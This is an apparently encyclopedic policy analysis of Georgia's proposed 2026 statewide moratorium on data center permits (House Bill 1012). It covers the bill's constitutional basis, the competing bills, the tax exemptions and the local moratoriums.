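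The bill made no provision for applications still pending on July 1. In 2011, a Georgia court found that billboard companies in a dispute with Fulton County had a vested right to a permit once they applied for a use that was lawful at the time, according to the legal guide *Zoning & Land Use in Georgia*. A data center developer who applied in June could have made the same argument, but it might not have worked against a temporary state law, because the state could have answered that it had only postponed the permit.

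The actual delay could have been shorter than eight months. The bill would have barred local governments from issuing permits, but not from accepting applications and reviewing plans. A county could have finished its review in February and issued the permit on March 1.

The end date also left the legislature little time. The 2027 session opens on January 11, so the General Assembly would have had seven weeks to pass permanent rules or extend the moratorium before it expired on March 1. In 2026, Crossover Day, the deadline for a bill to clear just its first chamber, was March 6. Cities and counties could have kept their own bans in place after March 1, since the bill did not limit those.

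### No study, no penalty and no limits on state agencies

House Bill 1012 was meant to give Georgia time to understand the impact of data centers, but it did not create a commission, require a report or fund research. State agencies, universities or legislative committees could still have studied the impact on their own. Local governments could have used the time between July and March to rewrite their zoning codes, but the bill did not require them to.

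The bill also named no penalty for a local government that issued a permit despite the ban. A neighbor or other opponent would presumably have had to sue to get the permit declared invalid. Some other land-use laws give the state a larger role. According to ACCG, the state can step in under the Metropolitan River Protection Act, which restricts building along the Chattahoochee River, when local governments fail to comply and the public interest requires it.

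As written, the bill would have let state agencies continue their work on data centers. The Environmental Protection Division could have issued air quality permits for backup generators, and the state could have kept granting sales tax exemptions. The PSC could have approved power plants, and Georgia Power could have signed contracts with large-load customers. The North Carolina bill, by comparison, also halted state agency approvals.

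The pause would have done little about the cost of the capacity the PSC approved in December 2025, because House Bill 1012 did not reopen that decision. An eight-month delay might have left other customers slightly worse off for a time, if it had postponed revenue from data centers while Georgia Power kept building for them. That effect would probably have been small, because many of the affected projects would not have drawn much power for years and minimum bills would have covered some of the shortfall.

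### State land-use power and local zoning

House Bill 1012 relied on Article III, Section VI, Paragraph II(a)(1) of the Georgia Constitution, which lets the General Assembly restrict land use to protect the state's natural resources, environment and vital areas.

Article IX of the constitution, reproduced in Justia's *Counties and Municipal Corporations*, also lets every county and city adopt plans and zone land. The General Assembly may still pass general laws "establishing procedures" for zoning. ACCG concludes that the state can set zoning procedures for counties, for instance by requiring a public hearing, but cannot limit the substance of their decisions. A county that wanted data centers could have argued on this basis that the choice belonged to its own commissioners.

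The simplest reply is that the bill dealt with permits. Article IX lists building codes and fire protection separately from zoning, and it lets the General Assembly regulate, restrict or limit local powers over them, but not withdraw those powers. An eight-month pause for one type of building looks much more like a restriction than a withdrawal. The argument is weakest for special use permits, which are part of zoning.

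The Supreme Court of Georgia has also upheld a state law that required a local certificate for construction. Under the Metropolitan River Protection Act of 1973, landowners needed a certificate to build or clear land within 2,000 feet of a 48-mile stretch of the Chattahoochee. When a landowner named Pope began building a tennis court without one, Atlanta ordered the work to stop. Pope argued that the legislature was exercising local zoning power, but the court rejected that argument in 1977.

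The court heard the case again a year later, when Pope argued that the restriction amounted to taking property without compensation. Hall (1978), writing for the majority in *Pope v. City of Atlanta*, found that the state's interest outweighed the landowner's. Hall cited the land-use clause, which was then in an earlier version of the constitution, and described this type of restriction as "unlike zoning". Hall reasoned that one tennis court might do little harm to the river, but that the state could consider the cumulative effect of development. Supporters of a statewide pause could have made the same point about data centers.

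The 1978 decision drew three dissents and is an imperfect comparison. Planners had studied the soil, slopes and vegetation along the river before they restricted building there. House Bill 1012 would have covered the whole state before anyone had done equivalent research. However, Pope faced a lasting restriction, while a data center developer would have had to wait eight months.

The bill also took its sentence about the state's "essential public interest" in minimum standards for land use word for word from another environmental law, published by Justia as *Promulgation of minimum standards and procedures for protection of natural resources* (2024). That law cites the same constitutional clause and has the Department of Natural Resources write standards for protecting mountains, river corridors, wetlands and water supplies, which local governments use in their plans. Copying the sentence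 tied the bill to an established use of state power, but the sentence fit awkwardly because House Bill 1012 contained no standards.

A 2001 court ruling about a gas station offers some further support. The city of Clarkston required gas stations to be at least 500 feet from schools, and a company that wanted to build one argued that the city had skipped the hearing notices required for zoning. According to *Current Legal Issues in Zoning*, the court ruled that a rule on one activity that applies throughout the city is not zoning. A statewide ban on data centers would likewise restrict one activity everywhere in Georgia. However, the court was interpreting the definition of zoning in a state statute, and the constitution might use the word more broadly.

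A later ruling may weaken ACCG's 2022 view of local zoning power. After McIntosh County raised the maximum house size in a historic district on Sapelo Island, residents petitioned for a referendum to repeal the change. The county sued, arguing that the referendum process in the constitution's home rule paragraph did not apply to zoning. The Supreme Court of Georgia sided with the residents. Ellington (2025) wrote in *Bailey et al. v. McIntosh County et al.* that the zoning paragraph contains "no separate grant of legislative power" to pass zoning ordinances.

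If counties get their zoning power from home rule instead, the limits on home rule should apply to it. One limit is that the General Assembly may restrict the power by general law, meaning a law that applies statewide, and House Bill 1012 was a general law. But this is an inference from a case about referendums, and the constitution still contains the sentence that mentions only zoning "procedures."

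The bill would probably have survived a challenge based on local zoning power, especially as applied to building permits. Unless a judge had blocked the data center ban early on, it could easily have expired before the appeals ended. McIntosh County, for example, sued in July 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled 14 months later.

### House Bill 1059

*House Bill 1059* (2026) would have stopped local permits for two and a half years, more than three times as long as House Bill 1012. It would also have created a Data Center Impact Assessment Commission.

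| | House Bill 1012 | House Bill 1059 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban binds from | July 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 |
| Ban ends | March 1, 2027 | December 31, 2028 |
| Titles of the Georgia Code | 8, 12, 25 and 36 | 8, 12, 25 and 46 |
| Permits issued before July 1, 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Study | None | Report due October 1, 2029 |
| Penalty | None | None |

The findings in House Bill 1059 are far more specific. They cover strain on the power grid and water supply, noise, diesel exhaust from backup generators, and the loss of land that could have gone to housing. They also link data centers to rising household utility costs. The bill puts the number of data centers operating or planned in Georgia at about 93, far fewer than Justice and Shepherd counted in December 2025.

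The bills covered different titles of the Georgia Code because each would have banned permits under "this title" and three others. House Bill 1012 would have gone in Title 36, on local government, and House Bill 1059 in Title 46, on public utilities and transportation. Read literally, House Bill 1059 did not cover special use permits or anything else local governments issue under Title 36. *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from the Georgia Municipal Association, describes the ban as covering any permit relevant to building a data center, which is broader than the text. The omission of Title 36 might not have mattered much in practice, because a developer would still have needed a building permit under Title 8.

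The commission would have had 14 members. The governor would have chosen three from the electricity business: one from an investor-owned utility, one from Georgia Transmission and one from an electric cooperative. The chair of the PSC would have named two commissioners or their designees. Legislative leaders would have picked six, with each chamber's minority leader choosing one. The last three seats would have gone to the heads of the state agencies for economic development, community affairs and technology. The bill reserved no seats for cities, counties, environmental groups or the data center industry, although legislative leaders could have chosen people from any of them.

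The commission could have held hearings and asked for testimony and documents, but the bill gave it no power to compel a private company to answer. State agencies would have had to cooperate only as far as the law allowed. These limits could have seriously restricted any study of electricity costs, since Georgia Power's minimum bills for data centers are confidential.

A larger problem with the schedule was that the ban would have ended in January 2029, nine months before the commission's "comprehensive three-year study" was due on October 1, 2029. Even if the commission had started work on July 1, 2026, three years would have taken it to the middle of 2029. Local governments could have resumed issuing permits without its findings, and the General Assembly's next regular session after the deadline would have opened in January 2030.

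The report was to recommend either a statewide zoning ordinance for data centers or a model ordinance that local governments could adopt. A model ordinance would have posed no constitutional problem, because cities and counties could have ignored it. A mandatory statewide ordinance would have tested the limits of state power over zoning much more directly than a temporary ban on permits.

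## The bill in the 2026 session: sponsors, opponents and defeat

Romman filed House Bill 1012 on January 16, 2026, and it died in a House committee without a vote when the session ended on April 2. It was one of at least 11 data center bills that year. Legislators passed none of them, even though the House and the Senate each approved much the same protection for household electricity bills.

### The sponsors' reasons

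Romman, a Democrat from Duluth, northeast of Atlanta, was running for governor at the time. Shortly before filing the bill, she told WSB-TV (2026) that the state needed a pause to "wrap our arms around" the data centers spreading across it. She told The Atlanta Voice (2026) on January 21 that she wanted more time, not an end to data centers.

Romman also said the bill had bipartisan support. The filed text lists one Republican, Jordan Ridley, and two other Democrats, Mary Margaret Oliver and Spencer Frye. Ridley said he did not oppose data centers either, but wanted local governments to have time to write zoning rules for them. The bill suited that aim better than it suited Romman's broader aims, because it would have stopped only local permits.

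Romman also argued that Georgians should first have a chance "to vote on PSC seats." Hubbard, elected in November 2025, had to run again in 2026 for a full term, and another seat was on the ballot. By the end of 2026, voters would have filled three of the five seats in just over a year. The winners of the 2026 races would take office in January 2027, two months before the pause was due to end.

But the PSC's own work would have continued during the pause. For example, Georgia Power could still have won approval for its OpenAI contract in August 2026. The pause would have helped the new commissioners mainly by delaying data centers that did not yet have permits.

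### Opposition and defeat in committee

The bill had its first reading on January 27 and its second on January 28, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1012* (2026), and went to the House Governmental Affairs Committee. BillTrack50's *GA HB1012* (2026) shows no later action and marks the bill dead on April 2, though it had effectively failed on March 6, Crossover Day.

There is no sign that the committee held a hearing. The bill's record would not necessarily list one, but an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) said lawmakers "never seriously considered" a moratorium.

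Romman said the Georgia Chamber of Commerce publicly opposed the bill before meeting with her. Jason Anavitarte, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, told WSB-TV that the financial arrangements of some data centers deserved debate, but that this did not require a yearlong pause.

The bill was unlikely to pass in any case. Its backers were mostly Democrats in a heavily Republican legislature, as Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature* pointed out. All five sponsors of House Bill 1059, the longer moratorium, were Democrats, led by Derrick Jackson, who was also running for governor. The session's two moratorium bills thus both came from Democratic candidates for governor, which probably did not help them win Republican support in an election year.

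### The other data center bills

Most of the debate that winter was about who would pay for data centers. These were the main bills:

| Bill | What it would have done | Votes | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 1012 | Barred local permits until March 1, 2027 | None | House committee |
| HB 1059 | Barred local permits until the end of 2028 and ordered a study | None | House committee |
| HB 1063 | Required protective terms in power contracts with data centers | House, 159–5 | Senate committee |
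| SB 34 | In its original form, barred utilities from charging households for data center costs | Senate committee, 9–3, for a weaker version | Senate floor |
| SB 410 | Ended sales tax exemptions for new data centers and required contract terms like those in HB 1063 | Senate, 32–21 | House committee |
| SB 476 | Cut income taxes and ended the data center exemption to help pay for it | Senate, 32–18 | Talks between the chambers |
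| SB 408 | Ended the data center exemption five years early | None | Senate committee |

Other proposals would have required companies to disclose how much water and electricity their data centers used, and barred local governments from signing nondisclosure agreements that hid those figures. None reached the governor, according to Inside Climate News.

### Protecting household electricity bills

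House Bill 1063 had much stronger backing than the moratorium. Brad Thomas, its Republican author, chaired a special House committee that had traveled the state to study data centers, and House Speaker Jon Burns was a sponsor, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia HB 1063* (2026). The House voted on February 2 to move the bill from its energy committee to Thomas's committee, and passed it on February 17.

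The bill would have required contracts with new data centers to protect other customers from the data centers' costs. The PSC had adopted similar rules in 2025. Thomas argued that a law was still worth having because a future commission could not quickly undo it. Romman objected during the House debate that the bill "simply codifies the status quo", according to Capitol Beat's *Bill limiting data center costs from being passed on to residents* (2026). Both claims can be true, since the bill would have made the existing protection harder to undo but would not have strengthened it.

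Senate Bill 34, by Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican from Rome in northwest Georgia, would have gone further by banning utilities from charging households for the cost of serving data centers. The bill had stalled in 2025, and consumer groups made it their priority again in 2026.

The difference would have mattered most when a contract failed. Suppose a data center closed owing Georgia Power $500 million, and the utility could recover only $300 million. Under House Bill 1063, the PSC could have let Georgia Power collect the remaining $200 million from all its customers. Hufstetler's original bill would have prevented the utility from charging households, so shareholders or other customers would have had to pay.

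Georgia Power and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, opposed the ban. Aaron Mitchell, a senior vice president at Georgia Power, argued that deciding which customers cause which costs is the essence of setting rates and therefore the PSC's job. PSC chairman Jason Shaw also asked senators to preserve the commission's flexibility, according to Lake Oconee News' *Senate panel rewrites bill protecting Georgians from data centers' power costs*. Bob Sherrier, a lawyer with the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that the commission would lose only the flexibility to charge households and small businesses for data centers.

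Mitchell had a point, since a power plant feeds the whole grid and someone has to decide how much of its cost is due to data centers. But Hufstetler's bill would have left that decision to the PSC and only barred it from passing the data centers' share on to households.

On February 24, the Senate Regulated Industries Committee replaced the ban with language from House Bill 1063. The Data Center Coalition preferred the new version, and Georgia Power said it was neutral. Two days later, Hufstetler tried to restore the original bill with an amendment on the Senate floor. About a dozen Republicans had signed on, and Democrats supported it, according to Georgia Recorder (2026). If all those Republicans had joined the 21 Democrats who voted together on another data center bill the next week, the amendment would have had about 33 votes in the 56-seat Senate.

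Senate leaders, including Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, ended the day's session before a vote. Jones presides over the Senate and was running for governor. Critics accused him of favoring data centers because his family owns part of a real estate development that is trying to attract them. The Senate never voted on Senate Bill 34.

### What the tax exemption costs

In February, the Governor's Office of Planning and Budget estimated that Georgia would give up $2.5 billion in sales tax on data center equipment in fiscal 2026, the year ending that June. Eight months earlier, the state had predicted about $327 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The budget office expected the figure to reach nearly $3 billion in fiscal 2027.

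The $2.5 billion estimate appeared in the state's tax expenditure report, which lists the revenue lost to tax breaks. Such an estimate is the tax that companies would otherwise owe on their expected purchases. Georgia's sales tax is 4%, and local sales taxes add an average of 3.49%, so $2.5 billion corresponds to about $33 billion in purchases in one year.

This figure is far higher than the $474.2 million that Justice and Shepherd gave for 2025, but the two measure different things:

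- Justice and Shepherd counted only state tax, while the $2.5 billion includes local tax. The state's share of the larger figure is about $1.3 billion.
- They studied only the data center exemption created in 2018. The budget office also counted a separate exemption for companies that buy more than $15 million in computer equipment. Some other kinds of companies can use that one too.
- The data center boom continued. Their projection for 2026 was $625.1 million in state tax, or about $1.2 billion with local tax included.

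The second exemption presumably accounts for much of the remaining gap, though the two estimates may also rest on different forecasts of construction.

Georgia recovers only a small part of this money through other state taxes. In 2025, building and operating data centers that would not have existed without the exemption brought in $41.5 million in state tax, according to Justice and Shepherd. They credited the exemption with 10,146 jobs, most in construction, at a net cost to the state of about $43,000 each. These figures are corrected. State auditors published inflated ones on Christmas Eve and revised them in mid-January, Georgia Public Broadcasting reported in *Error in state auditors’ data center review inflated job production* (2026).

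Local governments do better than the state. A typical three-building complex near Atlanta would pay $27.8 million in property tax even after local tax breaks. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center company Equinix, said the exemption moves tax revenue from the state to local governments.

### Attempts to end the exemption

Ending the exemption would at first have raised far less than $2.5 billion. The amount depended on what happened to companies that already had exemption certificates and whether new data centers could use the other exemption instead.

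Senate Bill 410, filed on January 15, originally addressed neither problem. It would have stopped the state from issuing new data center certificates but left the equipment exemption open until it expired at the end of 2028. In *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410 (LC 59 0263)* (2026), state auditor Greg Griffin and budget director Richard Dunn gave senators an estimate of the bill's effect, prepared by Georgia State University. Data centers were expected to buy $19 billion of exempt equipment in 2027. Existing data centers would make $6.8 billion of those purchases and keep their exemption, and another $10.1 billion would qualify for the equipment exemption, leaving only about $2.2 billion to tax.

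A later draft closed the equipment exemption to data centers and ended existing certificates on January 1, 2027. The estimates for the two drafts, the second from Griffin and Dunn (2026), in *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410 (LC 59 0344S)*, show how much this mattered:

| Added state revenue, in millions | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2029 | Fiscal 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | $54.5–77.8 | $225.2–321.7 | $391.4–559.1 |
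| Later draft | $364.7–479.0 | $573.8–819.8 | $612.5–875.1 |

The lower figure in each range assumes that companies would build 30% less without the exemption, in line with Justice and Shepherd's findings. Local governments would have gained almost as much as the state.

The Senate Finance Committee settled on a compromise, printed in the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 410* (2026), that would have stopped new certificates under both exemptions but let companies keep the ones they had. It would probably have raised an amount between the two estimates.

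The committee's version also required protective terms, much like those in the PSC's 2025 rule, in contracts with customers of 100 megawatts or more. It stated that a contract "may" run longer than the standard term, so it allowed longer contracts but did not require them. Under a separate statement of intent, large customers, not households, would bear the added costs of serving those large customers. But that statement would not have become part of the Georgia Code, and judges could consult it in a lawsuit or ignore it. Capitol Beat's *Georgia Senate GOP Targets Data Centers* (2026) reports that when one senator asked whether this meant the statement "might matter and it might not", a colleague who is a lawyer agreed.

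The committee approved the bill unanimously on March 3. In the full Senate three days later, every Republican who voted supported it and every Democrat who voted opposed it. Anavitarte then accused the Democrats of voting to keep $1.3 billion in corporate subsidies. That was misleading, because several Democrats, including Elena Parent of Atlanta, had sponsored Senate Bill 408, which would have ended the data center exemption early, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 408* (2026). Parent attacked Senate Bill 410 because she thought its protection for households was too weak.

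Democrats had prepared amendments to add Hufstetler's ban and a council to represent households in rate cases. Republicans blocked them with a procedural motion, according to Georgia Recorder's *Georgia lawmakers move to wind down perks for data centers* (2026). Hufstetler agreed that the bill offered too little protection but voted for it as "a start". The bill reached the House Ways and Means Committee and had its second reading on March 10, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *SB 410* (2026).

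The Senate had also tried to end the data center exemption to help pay for an income tax cut. Senate Bill 476, which it passed on February 12, would have made the first $50,000 of income tax-free for individuals and the first $100,000 for married couples. Ending the exemption and some other tax breaks would have covered part of the cost, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Senate Votes to Slash Income Tax, End Data Center Breaks* (2026).

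Later in the session, the Senate Finance Committee made another attempt with House Bill 186. The Georgia House of Representatives' *2026 Composite Status* (2026) shows that the House had passed that bill in 2025 to remove a tax on the titles of some inherited vehicles. Because the bill had already passed one chamber, the Crossover Day deadline did not apply. The committee replaced the entire text with a repeal of the data center exemption for new projects, printed in the Georgia General Assembly's *HB 186* (2026). The House would still have had to agree to the change, and the repeal did not become law.

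### Why nothing passed

Leaders of the two chambers blamed each other. Burns said in a statement that House Bill 1063 had failed to get through the Senate, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact, punt on energy costs* (2026). Jones told the Associated Press that it was unfortunate the House had not acted. The Senate took no action on House Bill 1063 after sending it to committee on February 18, and the House never voted on Senate Bill 410.

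Industry opposition helps explain why Hufstetler's ban failed, but not why the weaker protection did, since Georgia Power did not object to it and both chambers had voted for it. But the House had passed it alone, while the Senate had combined it with an end to the tax exemptions. The most likely explanation is that the House did not want the tax changes and the Senate had little reason to pass the contract rules without them. Consumer groups also had little reason to push for the weaker protection, because the PSC's rule already did most of what it required.

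In the final tax negotiations, legislators kept the data center exemption. They agreed on a smaller income tax cut than the Senate had wanted, lowering the rate from 5.19% to 4.99% for 2026 with further cuts to follow. They repealed several other tax breaks to help pay for it, but the House refused to repeal the data center exemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026). Matt Brass, the Republican who had sponsored Senate Bill 410, said it "would've been nice to get it done" but called the session productive because of the tax cuts.

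Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition said the failed legislation would have signaled that Georgia was "closed for business". Mark Woodall, a lobbyist for the Sierra Club, said lawmakers had chosen big business over residents. The Associated Press mentioned the political influence of Georgia Power and the appeal of property tax revenue from data centers when local governments were under pressure to cut taxes for everyone else.

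Kemp may have been another obstacle. He had vetoed the 2024 suspension partly because of its short notice, and Senate Bill 410 would have taken effect as soon as he signed it. But the bill protected companies that already had certificates, which might have addressed some of his concerns. His office declined to comment on the bills.

The exemption for data centers therefore remains in place through 2031. Burns said the House would keep working on the contract rules before the next session, but legislators would have to start again with new bills in January 2027.

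## The case for and against a pause, and the record of local ones

Supporters of a statewide pause wanted to give local governments time to write rules, protect water and land, and stop developers from moving to whichever county had the weakest rules. Opponents warned that Georgia would lose jobs, property tax and investment. About 40 cities and counties had paused data centers on their own by September 2026, and construction around Atlanta reached a new high that summer.

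### Time to write rules

Many zoning codes did not mention data centers when the boom began. DeKalb County, on the east side of Atlanta, had no specific rules for them in July 2025. Cherokee County, north of the city, still had no dedicated ordinance in August 2026. Such places may treat a data center as an ordinary industrial building.

*Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat*, a guide for developers from the law firm Thompson Hine (Schrock, Benatar and colleagues, 2026), reports that 34 Georgia counties and 23 cities drafted data center rules in the year and a half to June 5, 2026. Almost four in five of the state's 159 counties had not. Rules that keep data centers at least 100 feet from neighboring homes are becoming more common. A proposal in Atlanta would require a special use permit for every new data center and require developers to disclose their expected water and energy use.

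Opponents can answer that local governments were writing these rules without a statewide ban, and that House Bill 1012 would also have stopped building in counties that had already adopted them. Rules were needed more in places where developers had only recently shown interest. By October 2026, cities in four southeastern counties were receiving inquiries, some for the first time, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Southeast Georgia confronts data center wave* (2026). Statesboro's planning director advised putting rules in place "before they come knocking at your door". A pause that ended in each county as soon as it adopted an ordinance would have given these places time to write rules while blocking less construction.

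### Water and land

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that shed all its heat this way would use about 9,400 gallons a day for every megawatt it drew. A 100-megawatt data center would use 940,000 gallons a day, about the same as 3,100 homes using 300 gallons each. The data centers operating around Atlanta in mid-2026 would use roughly 17 million gallons a day at full load.

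Actual water use could be far lower. The densest AI servers need a closed loop that recirculates the same liquid, according to CBRE's *State of the Market*. But the heat still has to leave the building. Operators can remove it with cooling towers, which evaporate water, or with fans and chillers, which need more electricity.

Georgians often cannot find out how much water a particular data center uses, and the 2026 disclosure bills did not pass. This uncertainty is a good reason for a study, but House Bill 1012 did not require one. An eight-month pause would have saved little water unless officials used the time to set limits.

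Data center revenue can also pay for water infrastructure. Tricia Pridemore, a PSC member, said one county on the Chattahoochee planned to use that revenue to rebuild an aging water system it could not otherwise afford to replace, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

The argument about land is weak for the state as a whole. If all 249 data centers announced by December 2025 were as large as the 831-acre Project Sail, they would cover about 207,000 acres, or less than 0.6% of Georgia. The argument is much stronger for people who live next to a proposed site, because a county cannot easily restore cleared forest, even though it can tighten its noise rules later.

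### Developers moving to the next county

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to slow data center construction, argues in its guide *Bans and Moratoriums* that a local pause may push a data center into a neighboring area with weaker protections. The institute therefore favors statewide pauses.

Georgia offers some evidence for this. Developers have announced large campuses in South Georgia and other rural areas, and CBRE cites "fewer entitlement hurdles" (easier zoning and other approvals) as one reason, according to WSB-TV's *Atlanta now leads North America in data center construction, report says*. But CBRE also cites access to transmission lines, and developers need large sites that are hard to find near Atlanta. It is unclear how many projects would have been located in the metro area if its counties had been more welcoming.

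A local pause can leave gaps. The one in Bulloch County, northwest of Savannah, covers only unincorporated land, so it does not bind the county seat, Statesboro. On August 18, 2026, while the county's pause was in force, Statesboro's city council approved a zoning change for a proposed data center. The developer may have preferred that site even without the county's pause. House Bill 1012 would have barred both governments from issuing permits, though the city could still have rezoned the land.

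If developers cross county lines to avoid a ban, some would presumably cross state lines to avoid a statewide one. The AI Now Institute mentions a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved to Mississippi. The institute treats this as a reason for a national pause, but Georgia legislators could reasonably have seen it as a reason not to act alone.

### Jobs

Justice and Shepherd estimated that data center construction directly employed 15,809 people in Georgia in 2025, at an average wage of about $78,000. The state's 63 active data centers had only 1,873 permanent employees, about 30 each. These permanent jobs pay well, with labor income averaging about $140,000.

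A pause would therefore have mostly affected construction workers. Crews on already permitted projects would have kept working, but new projects could not have replaced those that finished. Justice and Shepherd put the construction period at two to three years. If companies normally start projects at a steady pace, eight months without new starts would have cut the number of people building data centers by 22% to 33% by the end of February 2027. Based on the 2025 workforce, that is 3,500 to 5,300 jobs.

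Most of those jobs would have returned if the projects had gone ahead in March. A rush of permits before the deadline would also have reduced the loss.

Kemp said in June 2026 that poor parts of Georgia were begging for data centers to bring jobs (Hallas, 2026, *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia*). Keisha Lance Bottoms was the Democratic nominee for governor. The employment figures do not support high hopes for lasting jobs. But a poor county may still want a data center for the property tax revenue, and House Bill 1012 would have taken that choice away for eight months.

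### Property tax and the cost to schools

Property taxes provide about two-thirds of the tax revenue of Georgia's local governments, including school districts, according to *Passing the Buck* (Kanso and Young, 2026). A data center can pay a lot of property tax while adding few or no students to local schools.

Justice and Shepherd used four projects around Atlanta to describe a typical complex of three buildings. It is worth $2.28 billion, including $1.81 billion in servers and other equipment. Georgia taxes 40% of a property's value, so at the average local rate of 3.68%, the complex would owe $33.6 million a year. Local tax breaks would reduce this by 17.3%, to $27.8 million.

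Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Georgia lawmakers that data centers provide "a massive stable property tax base", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. The tax base is large, but its stability is less certain, because equipment accounts for 79% of the typical complex's value and companies replace it every three to five years. If a company stopped replacing its equipment, its tax bill would fall.

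Revenue also depends on honest valuation and on how much tax local officials give away. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that critics have accused Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, of undervaluing data centers. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, after receiving tens of millions of dollars' worth in Georgia, according to AJC's *Data Surge* (2026).

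If a pause delayed a typical data center complex by eight months, local governments would lose about $18.5 million once. If the company built in another state instead, they would lose $27.8 million every year. The cost to local governments would therefore depend mainly on how many companies built elsewhere.

Schools also lose money because of the sales tax exemptions. The watchdog group Good Jobs First estimated in October 2026 that Georgia's school districts would give up about $300 million this year (Jacobson, 2026, *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools*). It estimated losses of $3.6 million in Newton County and $35.5 million in Gwinnett County, the state's largest district. The group estimated that lost local sales taxes, including those that pay for school construction, could total $645 million.

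The $300 million is probably the schools' share of lost state tax. Justice and Shepherd projected that the state would forgo $761.6 million in 2027, and about 42 cents of every state tax dollar goes to education from pre-kindergarten through 12th grade, so the schools' share would be about $320 million. But the 30% of data centers that came because of the exemption would have paid Georgia no sales tax without it. Leaving them out would reduce the $300 million to about $210 million, unless the group's estimate already excludes them.

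A spokesperson for Cobb County's schools, which stand to lose an estimated $18 million, said the district had "not seen impacts on our schools from data centers". That is consistent with the estimate, because a district would not notice losing money it had never received.

A pause would not have recovered the sales tax that schools lose to the exemptions for data centers, because House Bill 1012 left those exemptions in place. Schools also get no sales tax from a data center that is never built. The cost to schools is a better argument for ending the exemptions than for a pause. At the average local rate of 3.49%, sales tax on the typical complex's equipment would bring in about $63 million, more than three times the property tax that would be lost to an eight-month delay.

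### Investment moving to other states

Georgia has competitors for data centers. At least 37 states offer tax breaks for them, and companies had 66 gigawatts under construction across North America in mid-2026, according to *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, a release from the real estate services firm JLL.

But a company cannot easily replace a site that has land and a contract for power. In the eight largest North American markets, tenants had leased 80.4% of the space under construction by mid-2026. The rest would last only about six months at the current pace of demand. Developers who had secured power in Georgia would probably have waited out an eight-month pause, while those still comparing sites could have gone elsewhere.

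They would also have had to believe that the pause would end on time, even though several Georgia counties extended their local pauses.

### Local power to refuse, and a rush for permits

Opponents can also argue that a statewide ban was unnecessary because local governments could already reject data centers. This is largely true when a project needs rezoning. But Effingham County's code allowed data centers "by right" on land zoned for heavy industry, including OpenAI's site, according to *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?* (Van Brimmer, 2026). Counties without zoning cannot block a project by denying rezoning. A local government also cannot refuse a project just across its border, even if its residents will hear the noise.

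The likely rush for permits is a serious objection to House Bill 1012. Cherokee County avoided such a rush by adopting a short pause, which kept developers from filing applications while it debated a longer one. Its commissioners approved the 30-day pause on July 21, 2026, and scheduled a public hearing on the longer one for August 18, according to WSB-TV's *30-day data center moratorium approved by Cherokee County commission* (2026). They then voted unanimously to extend the pause, more than doubling its length.

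The General Assembly could have reduced the rush by exempting only permits issued before the governor signed the bill, but developers would then have had less warning.

### City and county pauses since 2025

Georgia Public Broadcasting (2025) counted eight cities and counties that adopted pauses between March and October 2025. Schrock and colleagues listed 12 counties in June 2026, but their source for Carroll County was a Missouri television station, so they probably confused Georgia's Carroll County with one in another state. By September 1, about 40 local governments had adopted pauses, according to a Georgia Tech online tracker cited in *Savannah puts data centers on ice* (Magtoto, 2026).

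These numbers overstate the summer increase because the June list left out cities. Roswell, a suburb north of Atlanta, had adopted a pause in January, the month Romman filed her bill. Hampton and LaGrange had also adopted pauses by May, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Data Centers in Georgia* (2026). But local governments near the coast did adopt a wave of new pauses after OpenAI announced its Effingham County project in July.

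The table shows the first term of seven pauses. The figures for Douglas and Coweta come from SaportaReport.

| City or county | Adopted | First term |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | March 2025 | 90 days |
| Coweta County | 2025 | 180 days |
| DeKalb County | July 2025 | 100 days |
| Decatur County | April 2026 | Indefinite |
| Floyd County | June 2026 | 80 days |
| Cherokee County | July 2026 | 30 days |
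| Savannah | August 2026 | 155 days |

The six local pauses with fixed terms have a median length of 95 days, compared with 243 days for the statewide pause in House Bill 1012. Only Coweta County's reached the 180 days that the AI Now Institute recommends as a minimum. Its commissioners adopted the pause unanimously after residents began a petition against Project Sail.

Savannah paused large data centers before it had received a formal application for one. Its pause applies to projects that need at least 10 megawatts and 200,000 square feet of industrial space. If a project has to meet both thresholds, a compact AI data center could draw far more than 10 megawatts and still be exempt. Mayor Van Johnson has suggested making data centers a "special use", so that the planning commission and city council would review each proposal.

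The original length of a local pause is a poor guide to how long it will last. At least five counties have extended theirs: Bulloch, Cherokee, Cobb, DeKalb and Gordon. In August 2026, Cobb, northwest of Atlanta, extended its pause by 180 days, into 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026).

Bulloch's commissioners have struggled to decide what should follow their pause. On September 1, 2026, they voted 4–3 against a zoning change that would have kept data centers out for good, the chairman breaking the tie (Statesboro Herald, *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal*, 2026). At the meeting, one commissioner played a 60-decibel noise through a loudspeaker to imitate the sound he had measured near a data center in Memphis. On December 1, the three commissioners present voted to extend the pause another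 six months (Statesboro Herald, *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months*, 2026).

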